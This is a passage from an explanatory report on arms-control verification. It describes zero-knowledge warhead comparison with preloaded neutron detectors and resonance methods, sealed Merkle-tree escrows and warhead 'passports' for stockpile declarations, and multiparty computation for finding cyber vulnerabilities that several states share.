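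The entire distribution of the readings, not just its average, is independent of the secret μ. A program that generates random Poisson numbers with mean N_max could produce the same readings, so it serves as the simulator that a zero-knowledge proof requires.

The preload must contain noise for this to work. Suppose N_max is 5,000 and the warhead contributes 2,000 counts on average. If the host could create exactly 3,000 bubbles in advance, the total would still average 5,000, but its standard deviation would be √2,000, or about 45, instead of √5,000, or about 71. An inspector who saw enough readings could infer the warhead's average of 2,000 from the smaller spread. Preloading by neutron exposure supplies the missing noise.

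In the same example, suppose the host presents a dummy with a lighter part in place of a dense one, so that 2,300 counts get through at one position instead of 2,000. The detector there now averages 5,300, an excess of 300 counts or about 4.2 standard deviations. Noise alone produces a deviation this large, in either direction, about once in 45,000 readings. With a fifth of the exposure, N_max would be 1,000 and the excess 60 counts, only 1.9 standard deviations, which noise produces in about one reading in 17. The inspector would then have to combine readings from many detectors.

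In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser and colleagues simulated this second case with a British test object, an unclassified ball of concentric shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. They replaced its tungsten with lead and set N_max to 1,000. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of valid items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep missed fakes below 1%. For smaller diversions, they used 5,000 counts and simulated removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one segment of a ring.

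### Why the inspector assigns the detectors

Without the random choice in step 5, the host could reliably pass off a dummy by tailoring a preload to it, because a dummy combined with its own negative also gives a flat image. With one template and one dummy, the inspector matches each with its own preload half the time, and the host then escapes detection for that round. Five rounds raise the chance of detection to about 97%.

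Larger batches need fewer rounds. Philippe and colleagues consider a batch of 25 items and one template, with 26 preloads. If one item is a dummy and the host has made one preload to match it, the inspector pairs the two with probability 1/26, so a single round exposes the host about 96% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a mismatch is always visible. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for imperfect detection. If β is the probability that a mismatch goes unnoticed and n is the number of items including the template, the host escapes with probability at most

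1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

The host does best with a single dummy or with dummies for everything except the template. In both cases the inspector has a one in n chance of matching all the preloads by accident. With ten items and β = 0.1, the bound is 19%. That may be enough to deter cheating, and three independent rounds would bring the bound below 1%.

### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues also built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, arranged in a pattern under an aluminium hood, stood in for a warhead. A row of seven bubble detectors was behind the hood, about 110 cm from a 14-MeV neutron source.

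The experimenters first took ten radiographs of the reference pattern to calculate the preloads. They then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, ten times each. They limited each exposure to a level that would produce about 120 bubbles with no object in the way, because larger numbers of bubbles hid one another in the photographs used for counting. The ten exposures together gave an N_max of 1,191.

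The score for each result is the sum of the seven detectors' squared deviations from N_max, each divided by its expected variance. Genuine items should score around 7.

| Pattern under the hood | Score | Probability that a genuine item scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.60 | 0.47 |
| Reversed from left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 132.72 and 87.80 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
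| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The identical pattern gave a flat result, and three of the four altered patterns were unmistakable. The aluminium cube was borderline, since a test that tolerates 5% false alarms would reject it but one that tolerates only 1% would accept it. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size. This result is more informative about the method's limits than the other three, because a cheating host would choose the subtlest substitution that served its purpose.

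The noise was also larger than in the ideal protocol because calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference pattern added random errors. Part of this extra noise depended on the reference pattern, so it could leak information over many inspections, although the host can reduce it by taking more radiographs beforehand. A simplification in calculating the exposures also introduced an error of up to 2% in the preloads. With about 1,200 bubbles, the random noise is 3% and can hide this error, but 10,000 bubbles would reduce the noise to 1%, so a more sensitive inspection also needs more accurate preloads.

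The experiment confirmed that preload and exposure combine as the theory predicts, but it used no uranium or plutonium and covered only one orientation and one neutron energy.

### Telling isotopes apart

An image made with 14-MeV neutrons shows shape and density well but distinguishes isotopes poorly. Neutrons of this energy split uranium-235 and uranium-238 almost equally well, yet only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. A host might therefore keep its weapons-grade uranium and substitute a cheaper mix of the same shape.

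Glaser and colleagues propose a further measurement with slower neutrons, at about 0.3 MeV, which are more sensitive to differences in isotopic composition. In a simulation with N_max set to 10,000, this measurement distinguished an 8 cm ball of plutonium containing 93.7% plutonium-239 from one containing 81.2%.

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using a more specific signal in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). Their method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at sharply defined energies that differ from isotope to isotope. When a beam of gamma rays passes through a warhead, each isotope removes some of the rays at its own energies. The remaining rays hit a foil, and detectors record what the foil emits.

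The host keeps the composition of the foil secret. In simplified form, the signal for one isotope is proportional to

f · e^(−σd),

where d is the amount of the isotope in the beam's path through the warhead, σ measures how strongly it absorbs the rays, and f is the amount of the isotope in the foil. A warhead that absorbs half the rays, combined with four units in the foil, gives a signal of 2. So does a warhead that absorbs three quarters, combined with eight units. The inspector can't tell these cases apart, but if the template and the item give different signals with the same foil, they must differ inside. Measurements from several angles guard against a dummy that matches the template only along one line of sight.

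The protection is weaker than with preloaded detectors. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, object that the MIT method does not meet the zero-knowledge standard because the inspector sees scrambled measurements of the weapon. For example, an inspector who knows the largest amount of an isotope that a foil could contain can use the formula above to calculate an upper limit for the amount in the warhead. Turturica and Iancu also fault the Princeton method for its lack of isotopic detail. The slower neutrons would partly solve this problem, but so far the evidence for them comes from simulation.

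The MIT group tested the gamma-ray method in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017). They measured signals near 2.2 MeV from stand-ins for genuine warheads and for hoaxes, and the differences were large enough to distinguish the two with high confidence in realistic measurement times.

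The group also developed a neutron version. Particular isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies, so the energies missing from a beam indicate which isotopes it passed through. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, combined this effect with a template and a physical method of encryption. In their simulations, the system readily detected hoaxes and revealed neither the isotopes nor the geometry of the weapon. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed experimentally that the technique is feasible.

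### The template problem

*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the conclusions of a panel that spent a day examining the Princeton protocol in September 2014 at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The panel valued letting the inspector choose detectors late, because this gives the inspector some control even when the host owns the equipment. It was less convinced by the comparison with cryptography. Unlike a cryptographic prover, who always wants to succeed, a host may occasionally want a test to fail, as a threat or to keep a rival uncertain. Computers can also repeat a proof thousands of times, while each neutron measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, though large batches reduce this difficulty.

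The panel's more basic objection was that the protocol shows only that items are alike. If every container were empty, they would all still match. At least one item must be a warhead that the inspector has accepted on other grounds, and the panel saw no way to avoid this. The template must also be available at every inspection, so both sides would have to guard it for years with seals and surveillance that both trust. The panel left open whether a future protocol could compare an item with the template as it was at the start of the treaty.

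Glaser says in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) that a single good warhead is enough to verify others. The best place to find one is on a missile that the host relies on for its defence. A host could plant a fake there in advance, so the Sandia panel suggests that the inspector pick several deployed warheads at random and compare them with one another using the same protocol.

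For example, suppose a state has 400 deployed missiles with one warhead each and has secretly put dummies on 40 of them. If the inspector picks five, the probability that all five are dummies is less than one in 100,000. The comparison would reveal a mixture of real warheads and dummies. To have a good chance of passing off a dummy as the template, the state would have to disarm most of its missiles.

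This solution works only for warhead types still in service, because each type needs its own template and a withdrawn type has no deployed examples. For withdrawn types, the parties would need records of origin that both accept, or would have to return to attribute checks.

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), a Chinese group, propose doing without a template, arguing that templates can leak information and restrict each check to one design. They built a library of simulated examples and trained a neural network to judge from the results of a randomised inspection whether an item is a real warhead. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project had completed only its first step, and the group withheld specific data because warhead designs are classified. Without a template, inspectors have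 to trust the training library instead. If they can't see the designs in it, they can't tell whether the network has learned to recognise warheads or whatever else the host included.

### Trusting the equipment

A flat result is convincing only if a measurement took place. The host could place blank detectors behind empty containers, or fully preloaded ones in front of a neutron source that doesn't work. Every detector would show N_max in both cases.

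Such tricks are easier to catch with bubble detectors than with an information barrier, which becomes too sensitive to examine after use. The inspector monitors the neutron source with separate equipment. Before the inspection, the inspector can choose which detectors to use and take others home for calibration. Afterwards, the inspector can select used detectors, have the gel compressed to erase the bubbles, and expose the detectors to neutrons again. The host has little reason to refuse, since a detector that reads N_max holds no secret.

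The Princeton experiment still used an electronic neutron generator, a camera and counting software. In an article for the American Physical Society, also titled *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser predicts that the host will insist on its own electronics. His colleague Goldston proposes that both sides develop simple equipment together, so that each knows what to expect when it arrives.

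As a further safeguard, the Sandia panel suggests letting the inspector bring an object that should fail the test. If it passes, the equipment is not measuring anything. But a proper failure exposes part of the host's preload, so the host would have to reveal something about its weapon to prove the test works.

The protocol also has to limit what the inspector can measure. Neutrons make detector materials slightly radioactive, and measuring this radioactivity might reveal something about the preload. Philippe and colleagues therefore assume that the inspector works in view of both parties and has access only to the bubble counts. The host has to enforce these rules, whereas a cryptographic proof protects the secret even if the verifier breaks the rules.

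### What a failed test reveals

When an item doesn't match its preload, the leftover image reveals information about the weapon. Glaser regards this as a deterrent, because a host that cheats repeatedly will eventually expose its own secrets. The Sandia panel points out that honest hosts run the same risk. For example, if a container sits slightly out of position, the edges of its parts appear as lines of high and low counts. If the neutron source never turns on, the detectors display the entire preload.

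Small errors could leak the design gradually. Suppose the source always delivers 1% too few neutrons. A detector behind a part of the warhead that lets through 2,000 counts will average 20 below N_max, and one behind a part that lets through 4,000 will average 40 below. In a single test with 5,000 counts, noise of about 71 counts hides both shortfalls. Over 100 tests, the noise in the average falls to about 7, and an image of the warhead begins to show. The zero-knowledge property therefore depends on accurate alignment and exposure throughout the life of a treaty.

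Both groups suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector could still see that some counts were wrong, but not where they came from. This protects the geometry and has little downside, because simple statistical tests ignore location. The panel cautions that the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

Glaser and Goldston also propose that the host examine the results before releasing them. To prevent the host from altering anything, someone first photographs the detectors and leaves the film undeveloped as a commitment. If the host finds no leak, it releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the developed photographs. In another version, the host examines only some of the detectors and the inspector later reads the rest.

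These commitments stop a host from changing a bad result but not from withholding it. The panel warns that a right to withhold results would weaken the benefit of the inspector's random choice. A cheating host could refuse to release results until the inspector happened to give every dummy its matching preload. The treaty would therefore have to limit refusals, but an honest host might use one up because a container was misaligned. An independent neutron monitor and an alignment check before each exposure would make such accidents rarer.

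### How ready the methods are

Work since 2023 has moved towards practical inspections, though no method is routine yet. The most direct progress is reported in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025). The system is passive, meaning that it records neutrons from the item itself instead of using an external beam. This removes the risk of an inaccurate exposure from a neutron generator, but the item must emit enough neutrons of its own. A patterned mask in front of the detector protects the item's geometry. The pattern is antisymmetric, with open areas on one side corresponding to blocked areas on the other, so contributions from matching objects can cancel out. Sweany and colleagues demonstrated both a correct acceptance and a correct rejection. They also developed authentication procedures intended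 to help the system meet the requirements for use in nuclear facilities, where it has not yet been accepted.

Turturica and Iancu instead use a neural network to compare encrypted gamma-ray measurements of the item and the template. They tested it only on simulated data, and limits in the encryption software meant they had to use a small network that examined a single point of each object. It classified all the validation samples correctly without encryption and 93.4% with it. The inspector would still have to bring a genuine warhead for comparison. The host would own the measuring equipment, and encryption protects the data only after the measurement, so it doesn't show that the host hasn't faked the measurement.

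Tests, mainly on simple objects and stand-ins, therefore support the basic physics of the Princeton and MIT methods. Before inspectors could rely on them, researchers would have to show that the methods detect small diversions in real weapon materials and that their errors stay small enough to protect the design over many inspections. The host's security authorities would also have to certify the equipment, and the parties would have to agree on templates.

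A successful comparison would apply to only one container on one occasion. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that these systems often depend on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. To count warheads across an arsenal, states would also need seals and records that link each tested container to later declarations.

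## Sealed declarations of warhead stockpiles

Tracking warheads over time has to start from a list of the warheads a state owns, and no treaty between the United States and Russia has produced one. New START left out warheads in storage and all shorter-range weapons, of which the US government estimates Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) found no declarations or measures to confirm how many weapons the stockpiles contained.

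### Why states resist a full list

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) quotes a 1997 National Academy of Sciences proposal for deep cuts to the American and Russian arsenals. Each side would declare the location, type and status of every nuclear device, the history of every device it had ever made, and the operating records of its weapons facilities. An enemy could use such a declaration as a target list. The danger is greatest at the start of talks, when the declaring state has received nothing in return and the talks may still fail.

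The main example is North Korea. American plans called for a detailed declaration early on, which would have given the United States a map of North Korea's nuclear sites that it could use for a preventive attack. But the United States has publicly committed to verifiable disarmament, so it could hardly accept a deal without a useful declaration.

If the state instead disclosed its sites in stages, it could adjust each instalment to fit what its rival had already found. Suppose it has 150 sites, plans to hide ten and discloses 30 a year. If satellite images expose one of the ten in the second year, the state can add that site to the third instalment, and nobody can show that it had planned to hide it. The instalments would always agree with the rival's intelligence and might add little to it.

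A commitment removes this freedom because it fixes the whole list on the first day. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe, and in 2005 a National Academies committee suggested cryptography for nuclear declarations. Philippe and colleagues worked out a detailed scheme in which the state keeps its list and hands over only a seal. They call it an escrow, although no third party holds anything.

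### One seal for a whole country

The simplest escrow would be a single commitment to the entire list, but opening it would reveal everything at once. Philippe and colleagues therefore use a Merkle tree, which combines many seals into one. With four sites whose seals are s₁ to s₄, the state calculates

a = H(s₁, s₂), b = H(s₃, s₄), root = H(a, b),

where H is a hash function, and publishes only the root. To open site 4, it hands over that site's entry and random value, along with s₃ and a. The rival computes s₄ from the entry, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the published one. If they match, site 4 was on the list from the beginning. The rival also holds s₃ and a, but these hide their contents. Doubling the number of entries adds only one string to the proof.

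The scheme gives every point on the map its own place in the tree. For North Korea, it uses a grid of 151,200 points spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. Each point's coordinates, written in binary, form an 18-digit key, and each digit determines whether the path from the root turns left or right. Since North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites, more than 99.8% of the entries record that nothing is there.

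The empty entries hide the number of sites. They also let the state prove that its declaration lists nothing at a given location, which with an ordinary sealed list would require opening the whole list. Because each location has only one place in the tree, the state can't keep a spare entry elsewhere and produce it when needed. Every entry, including the empty ones, needs its own random value. Otherwise all the empty entries would have the same seal, and the strings the state hands over with each opening would reveal which neighbouring areas were empty.

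Each entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, and contains a second seal. The second seal covers the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts and isotopic composition of uranium and plutonium. The state can therefore reveal a location at one stage of the talks and the inventory later, just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number that the inspectors supplied, which proves that the state made the seal after receiving that number.

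### Opening the list in step with diplomacy

Under the plan, North Korea would first freeze production, seal its declaration and promise not to move weapons between sites. Satellites could watch for movements. Inspectors would then visit the sites, compare what they found with the opened entries, and attach a unique tag to each accountable item. Each round of openings could follow a concession from the other side. If the talks collapsed after North Korea had opened the entries for 30 of 150 sites, the United States would know those 30 locations and the other 120 would remain sealed.

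How much the inspections prove depends on who chooses their order. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. If North Korea chose the order, it could leave every false entry until last, and successful inspections before then would give no information about the remaining entries.

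The seal alone also proves very little, because any random 256-bit string looks like a root. A state could build the tree properly for the 30 sites it intends to show and fill the remaining branches with meaningless strings. The rival would discover this only when the state failed to open them. A succinct proof that every entry has the agreed format would prevent this, but the state could still stop opening entries, so the rival needs something to withhold if that happens.

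### Tracking warheads after the first declaration

A sealed list goes out of date as soon as a warhead moves. The North Korean plan avoids this problem by freezing movement, but the United States and Russia routinely move warheads for maintenance. Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov address this in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* by giving each warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed entries covering its life.

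Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner writes a new entry with eleven fields. They include the time, location, status, operation and people responsible, as well as serial numbers for the warhead's second stage and for two parts that wear out, a tritium bottle and a battery. Another field contains the seal of the previous entry, so if the owner later changed an old entry, it would no longer match the seal recorded in the next one. The owner seals each field separately, combines the seals in a small Merkle tree, and sends the root to the other state. Since the field linking to the previous entry is also sealed, the recipient can't tell which roots belong to the same warhead.

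With each root comes a succinct proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under agreed rules. Perry and Zhukov drew up sample rules with retired officials of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency who knew both countries' inventory systems. They include the following:

- Locations, statuses and operations must come from fixed lists.
- When an American warhead changes custody, the entry must name two different people.
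- After a Russian warhead passes to a rail crew, the next operation must be a rail shipment.
- A warhead delivered to a missile at the Minot or Malmstrom base must arrive within six hours.
- If a Russian operation removes a limited-life part, at least one of the two fields for such parts must be empty.

Real operations sometimes break such rules. In one of their examples, a Russian warhead travels by train from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure. The treaty allows 72 to 80 hours for the journey, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't produce the normal proof, so it proves instead that it has marked the entry as an exception, and it opens the field that explains why. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. The treaty would need to limit such exceptions, or a state could use them to cover any irregular movement.

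The sample rules apply to successive entries for a single warhead, and none of them limits the total number of warheads. A treaty with a ceiling would need another proof covering all current entries together. Perry and Zhukov want to hide how many warheads each side is tracking, but at the start the states exchange seals for all their existing warheads. If each warhead has one seal, the other side can count the seals. Dummy records could disguise the number, though a treaty on total stockpiles might require the states to disclose it anyway.

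At agreed intervals, each side may pick some of the other's seals and ask to see particular fields. In one example, the United States marks a warhead at its Pantex plant in Texas as inactive and then carries out maintenance on it. Russia later asks to see the operation, the location and the previous link in the second entry, and learns that the entry records maintenance in Texas. Russia can also infer that the earlier entry listed the same warhead as inactive at the same place, because the rules allow no other history. Stricter rules increase this residual leakage because they let the other side deduce more from each opened field.

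The timing of the messages also leaks information. States must send an update when an event occurs, so a rival that sees a convoy leave a base can look for a seal that arrives soon afterwards. A sudden rise in the number of messages might reveal that a state is moving weapons in a crisis. Sending dummy updates at a steady rate would reduce both leaks but take additional resources.

Perry and Zhukov used a working prototype to measure the computing time and storage these proofs require. Their team showed an early version to the US State Department in 2023. On a rented server with 64 GB of memory, preparing one proof took about four and a half minutes and generating it took another 33. Checking it took less than 25 milliseconds, and the proof was 384 bytes long. At 10,000 updates a day, the owner would need roughly 260 such servers running continuously, which a nuclear power could afford, and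 the other side would have to store about 22.3 GB over 30 years.

Much of the computation in these proofs comes from using two hash functions, an American standard and a Russian one, because neither state trusts the other's. A newer function designed for succinct proofs needs over 200 times fewer steps than the American standard for the same basic check. Using it would make the proofs much faster, but both governments would have to accept a function that neither has standardised.

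### From records to warheads

The seals cover rows in a database. Perry and Zhukov propose taking the data from the inventory systems that the two states already use, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. They argue that these records are reliable because an error could leave a weapon unaccounted for, and because foreign intelligence might notice discrepancies if a state kept a false set. But a state could keep accurate records for its own use and send seals made from a doctored copy, so the protocol depends mostly on the risk that foreign intelligence would notice.

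The prototype also has no physical tag that links a passport to a warhead. The serial numbers in the passport belong to parts that an inspector could not normally examine. Tags like those in the North Korean plan could provide that link if the owner could not move them to another object.

Perry and Zhukov accept that their system would have to work alongside on-site inspections and technical monitoring. It would give inspectors a precise declaration to check. Before a visit to a base, the host would open the location fields in the passports of all the warheads there. If it opened 12 and the inspectors found 13 warheads, the host could not claim that it had been about to declare the last one. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the 12 declared objects were real warheads.

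### What a random sample can detect

Inspectors can't visit every site each year, but a sample can be enough to deter false entries. Suppose a state declares 100 sites, five of the entries are false, and inspectors choose 20 sites at random. As in the earlier example of 50 bases, the probability that they visit at least one of the false ones is

1 − C(95, 20)/C(100, 20) ≈ 0.68.

If the inspectors visit another 20 sites the following year, the probability rises to about 93%. Reaching 95% would take 45 visits in total. The probability depends heavily on the number of false entries. Twenty visits would expose the state about 90% of the time if there were ten false entries, but only 20% of the time if there were one.

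This calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a false entry when they inspect the site. The seal stops the state from correcting its records after it learns where the inspectors are going, but the state could still move warheads to make a false entry true. The inspectors therefore need to arrive soon after naming a site or watch the roads in the meantime.

### Sites that nobody declared

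Inspectors sample sites only from the declared list, so if a state declares 100 sites honestly and hides five more, they will find nothing wrong even if they visit all 100.

Garfinkel explains that cryptography offers little help here because zero-knowledge proofs should be no more powerful than traditional ways of demonstrating a claim. They can remove the need to reveal the evidence, but the prover must still have it. A state needs only one warhead to show that a warhead exists, but it would need evidence about every building, tunnel and vehicle to show that no prohibited material exists within its borders.

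In the North Korean escrow, for example, the state can open any of the 151,200 entries and prove that its declaration lists nothing there, but there may still be a hidden bunker at that location. If the country has five hidden sites at different grid points and inspectors search 20 points at random, they have about one chance in 1,500 of finding any of them, compared with the 68% chance of finding a false entry in the earlier example.

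Inspectors therefore need intelligence about where to look. Philippe and colleagues combine it with challenge inspections, in which one side demands an explanation of a particular site. If the United States suspects activity at an undeclared site, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the corresponding entry. If the site is on the list, the two sides schedule an inspection for later. If the entry is empty, a special inspection has to show that nothing prohibited is happening at the site.

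The seal makes a discovery much more damaging for a state that cheats. If the state were declaring its sites in stages, it could say that it had planned to declare the site the next year. With a sealed declaration, finding warheads at a site whose entry is empty proves that the original declaration was false. Philippe and colleagues conclude that North Korea would benefit from declaring everything from the start. This follows only if the expected harm from exposure outweighs the value of the hidden weapons to North Korea.

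That risk depends on how good the intelligence is. Suppose each hidden site has a 5% chance of discovery each year, independently of the others. Over ten years, a state with five hidden sites would face a 92% chance that at least one is found, compared with 40% for a state with one site. A small reserve is therefore much safer to hide than a large one. Satellites can track vehicles and construction but, as Perry and Zhukov point out, they can't distinguish nuclear from conventional equipment, and human sources may lie or misunderstand what they see.

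A challenge can reveal sensitive information about both sides. The challenger discloses something about what its satellites or spies have found when it names coordinates, and the challenged state may confirm a target by opening an entry. A rival with unlimited challenges could search for sealed sites one grid point at a time. A treaty would therefore have to limit the number of challenges. It would also need a short deadline for access, because a state can move a warhead by truck. A state could still refuse entry, and Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s showed that refusal doesn't prove a state is hiding weapons.

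### Keeping a seal closed for decades

Bunkers and missile silos can stay in use for half a century, so a sealed map of them may have to stay unreadable for just as long, even if researchers discover more cryptographic weaknesses like those announced in December 2026.

Hash functions can fail through a collision attack, in which someone finds two inputs with the same hash, or a preimage attack, in which someone finds an input that produces a given hash. For an n-bit hash, trying inputs at random takes about 2^(n/2) attempts to find a collision and 2^n to find a preimage. When Philippe and colleagues wrote, nobody had succeeded in a preimage attack on the functions recommended by the American standards agency, but collisions had undermined several older functions.

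A collision threatens binding because a state could prepare two lists with the same seal and later choose which to open. It must prepare both lists before handing over the seal, so a collision method found ten years later would not by itself let it change an old declaration. If a function begins to look weak, the state can seal the same data again with a stronger one, as Philippe and colleagues suggest, and prove in zero knowledge that the contents are unchanged. Resealing does not restore secrecy, because the rival still has the old seal.

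Using two hash functions at once doesn't necessarily protect the secret either. Perry and Zhukov place the American and Russian hashes side by side:

H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x).

To alter a sealed entry, a state would need a collision in both functions at the same time, so the seal remains binding if either function is sound. But an opponent could recover the data from either half of the seal, so it hides the data only as well as the weaker function does. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that preserve each property, binding and hiding, as long as one of the functions has it.

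The random values are another weak point, because in Perry and Zhukov's design each state derives all of them from a single long-term key. A spy who stole the key in year 25 could recalculate every random value since year 1 and test guesses about the sealed fields. Many of these fields are short codes from fixed lists, so a government might well guess them, especially in entries that the owner had partly opened. Storing a separate 32-byte random value for each field would take only about 40 GB for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years. The owner could then destroy the values for old entries once the treaty no longer required it to open them.

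Some commitments hide their contents even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a well-known one in 1991:

C = gᵐhʳ,

where m is the secret, r is a random number, g and h are public, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With small numbers it is easy to see why this works. Let g = 2, h = 3 and the prime be 23. If m = 4 and r = 6, then 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664, which leaves a remainder of 3. But m = 7 and r = 7 also give 3, and so does every other m from 0 to 10 with a suitable r. Someone who sees the 3 has no reason to prefer any of the eleven possibilities, however long they compute.

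The weakness is now in binding. A state that sealed a 4 could open it as a 7 if it could find the second value of r. With large numbers, finding it requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for today's computers but not for a sufficiently large quantum computer. The two states would also have to choose g and h so that neither knows a shortcut. Hash functions can also provide almost perfect hiding if the random values are much longer than the hash. Binding then requires only that nobody finds a collision, and known quantum algorithms speed up that search far less than they speed up solving discrete logarithms.

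If the declaring state uses an ordinary hash commitment, a future breakthrough could expose its secrets. An unconditionally hiding commitment shifts the risk to the verifier, because a breakthrough could let the state change its declaration. The verifier's risk is easier to manage, since it can ask for new commitments every few years, before the old ones become unsafe. The escrow could use unconditionally hiding commitments for its individual entries. The root would then also hide the entries unconditionally, since it is calculated entirely from strings that contain no information about the sites.

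### Limits after New START

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 total launchers each. Its expiry in February 2026 has left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Lewis and Stein also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries worked out a new framework, but President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

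Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by December. In September, a Kremlin spokesman quoted in DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) warned that the talks would take a long time and require detailed work by experts. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

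Without a cap on deployed weapons, the warheads in storage matter more, since either side could load them onto existing missiles. Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов* that Russia's envoy in Geneva has accused the United States of being ready to do so. A new treaty might therefore have to cover whole stockpiles. The two governments could seal their lists before agreeing on one, because Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow so that a state can commit to its declaration even before negotiations start. If they exchanged seals now, later negotiators would have a record that neither side could adjust after a build-up.

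## Proving cyber capabilities and finding shared vulnerabilities

A warhead still works after a rival learns its location or design, but a cyberweapon may not. It relies on an exploit, which is code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw, called a vulnerability. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can release a patch, and the exploit then fails on every computer where the patch is installed. Describing a cyberweapon to a rival may therefore be enough to destroy it, which makes cyberweapons the most severe case of the disclosure problem. Rivals also can't use satellites to count each other's exploits.

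Keeping a flaw secret also endangers the state that found it, since its own computers often run the same software. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, cite the exploit EternalBlue, which spread beyond its original owner in 2017. They argue that a state has less reason to keep a flaw secret if another state also holds it. An attack using the flaw might fail because the other state may already defend against it, and disclosure would lead to a patch that protects everyone. They designed a system to find these shared flaws without revealing the ones that the states don't share.

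### Comparing secret stockpiles

Two states can find the vulnerabilities they share only if they describe them in the same way. ExTRUST gives each vulnerability a short identifier made up of the class of weakness, the affected product, and the name of the faulty function (a named section of the program). The first two parts come from public catalogues.

In a first prototype, each state put a hash of every identifier on a shared blockchain, and anyone could look for duplicates. This protects the flaws poorly because two states must produce the same hash for the same flaw, which means they can't add random values as they would in an ordinary commitment. If a program has 100,000 functions and the catalogue has 500 classes of weakness, a rival could hash all 50 million combinations on an ordinary computer within minutes and compare them, unnoticed, with its copy of the blockchain.

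The main version of ExTRUST uses secure multiparty computation instead:

1. The states first compute the largest number of entries that any of them has. Each state fills its list up to that number with random dummies, which hides how many flaws it holds.
2. For each flaw, the state enters the hash of the identifier and two fresh random keys, one for "match" and one for "no match".
3. The computation merges the lists in order of their hashes, so that identical entries end up side by side, and compares neighbours.
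4. It publishes the appropriate keys in shuffled order.
5. Each state looks for its own keys, which are meaningless to everyone else.

A state learns which of its flaws at least one other state also holds, but not which state. The system doesn't publish the flaw, so the holders must still decide whether to tell the software's maker, unless a treaty requires them to. Reinhold and colleagues also describe variants that report a match only if three states hold the flaw, or only if particular states do, such as China and the United States.

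The protocol protects an honest state's entries even if all the others collude and break the rules. Reinhold and colleagues rejected secure enclaves, which would be faster, because states would have to trust the countries that make the chips.

They estimated these running times in minutes:

| Largest number of entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
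| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The estimates come from timing a random computation of the same size, rather than the matching program itself, on five servers with a simulated long-distance connection. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of states, but even eight hours is acceptable for a weekly comparison. Larger groups could hand the computation to a few servers run by neutral bodies, provided these bodies do not collude.

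### Different descriptions, guesses and omissions

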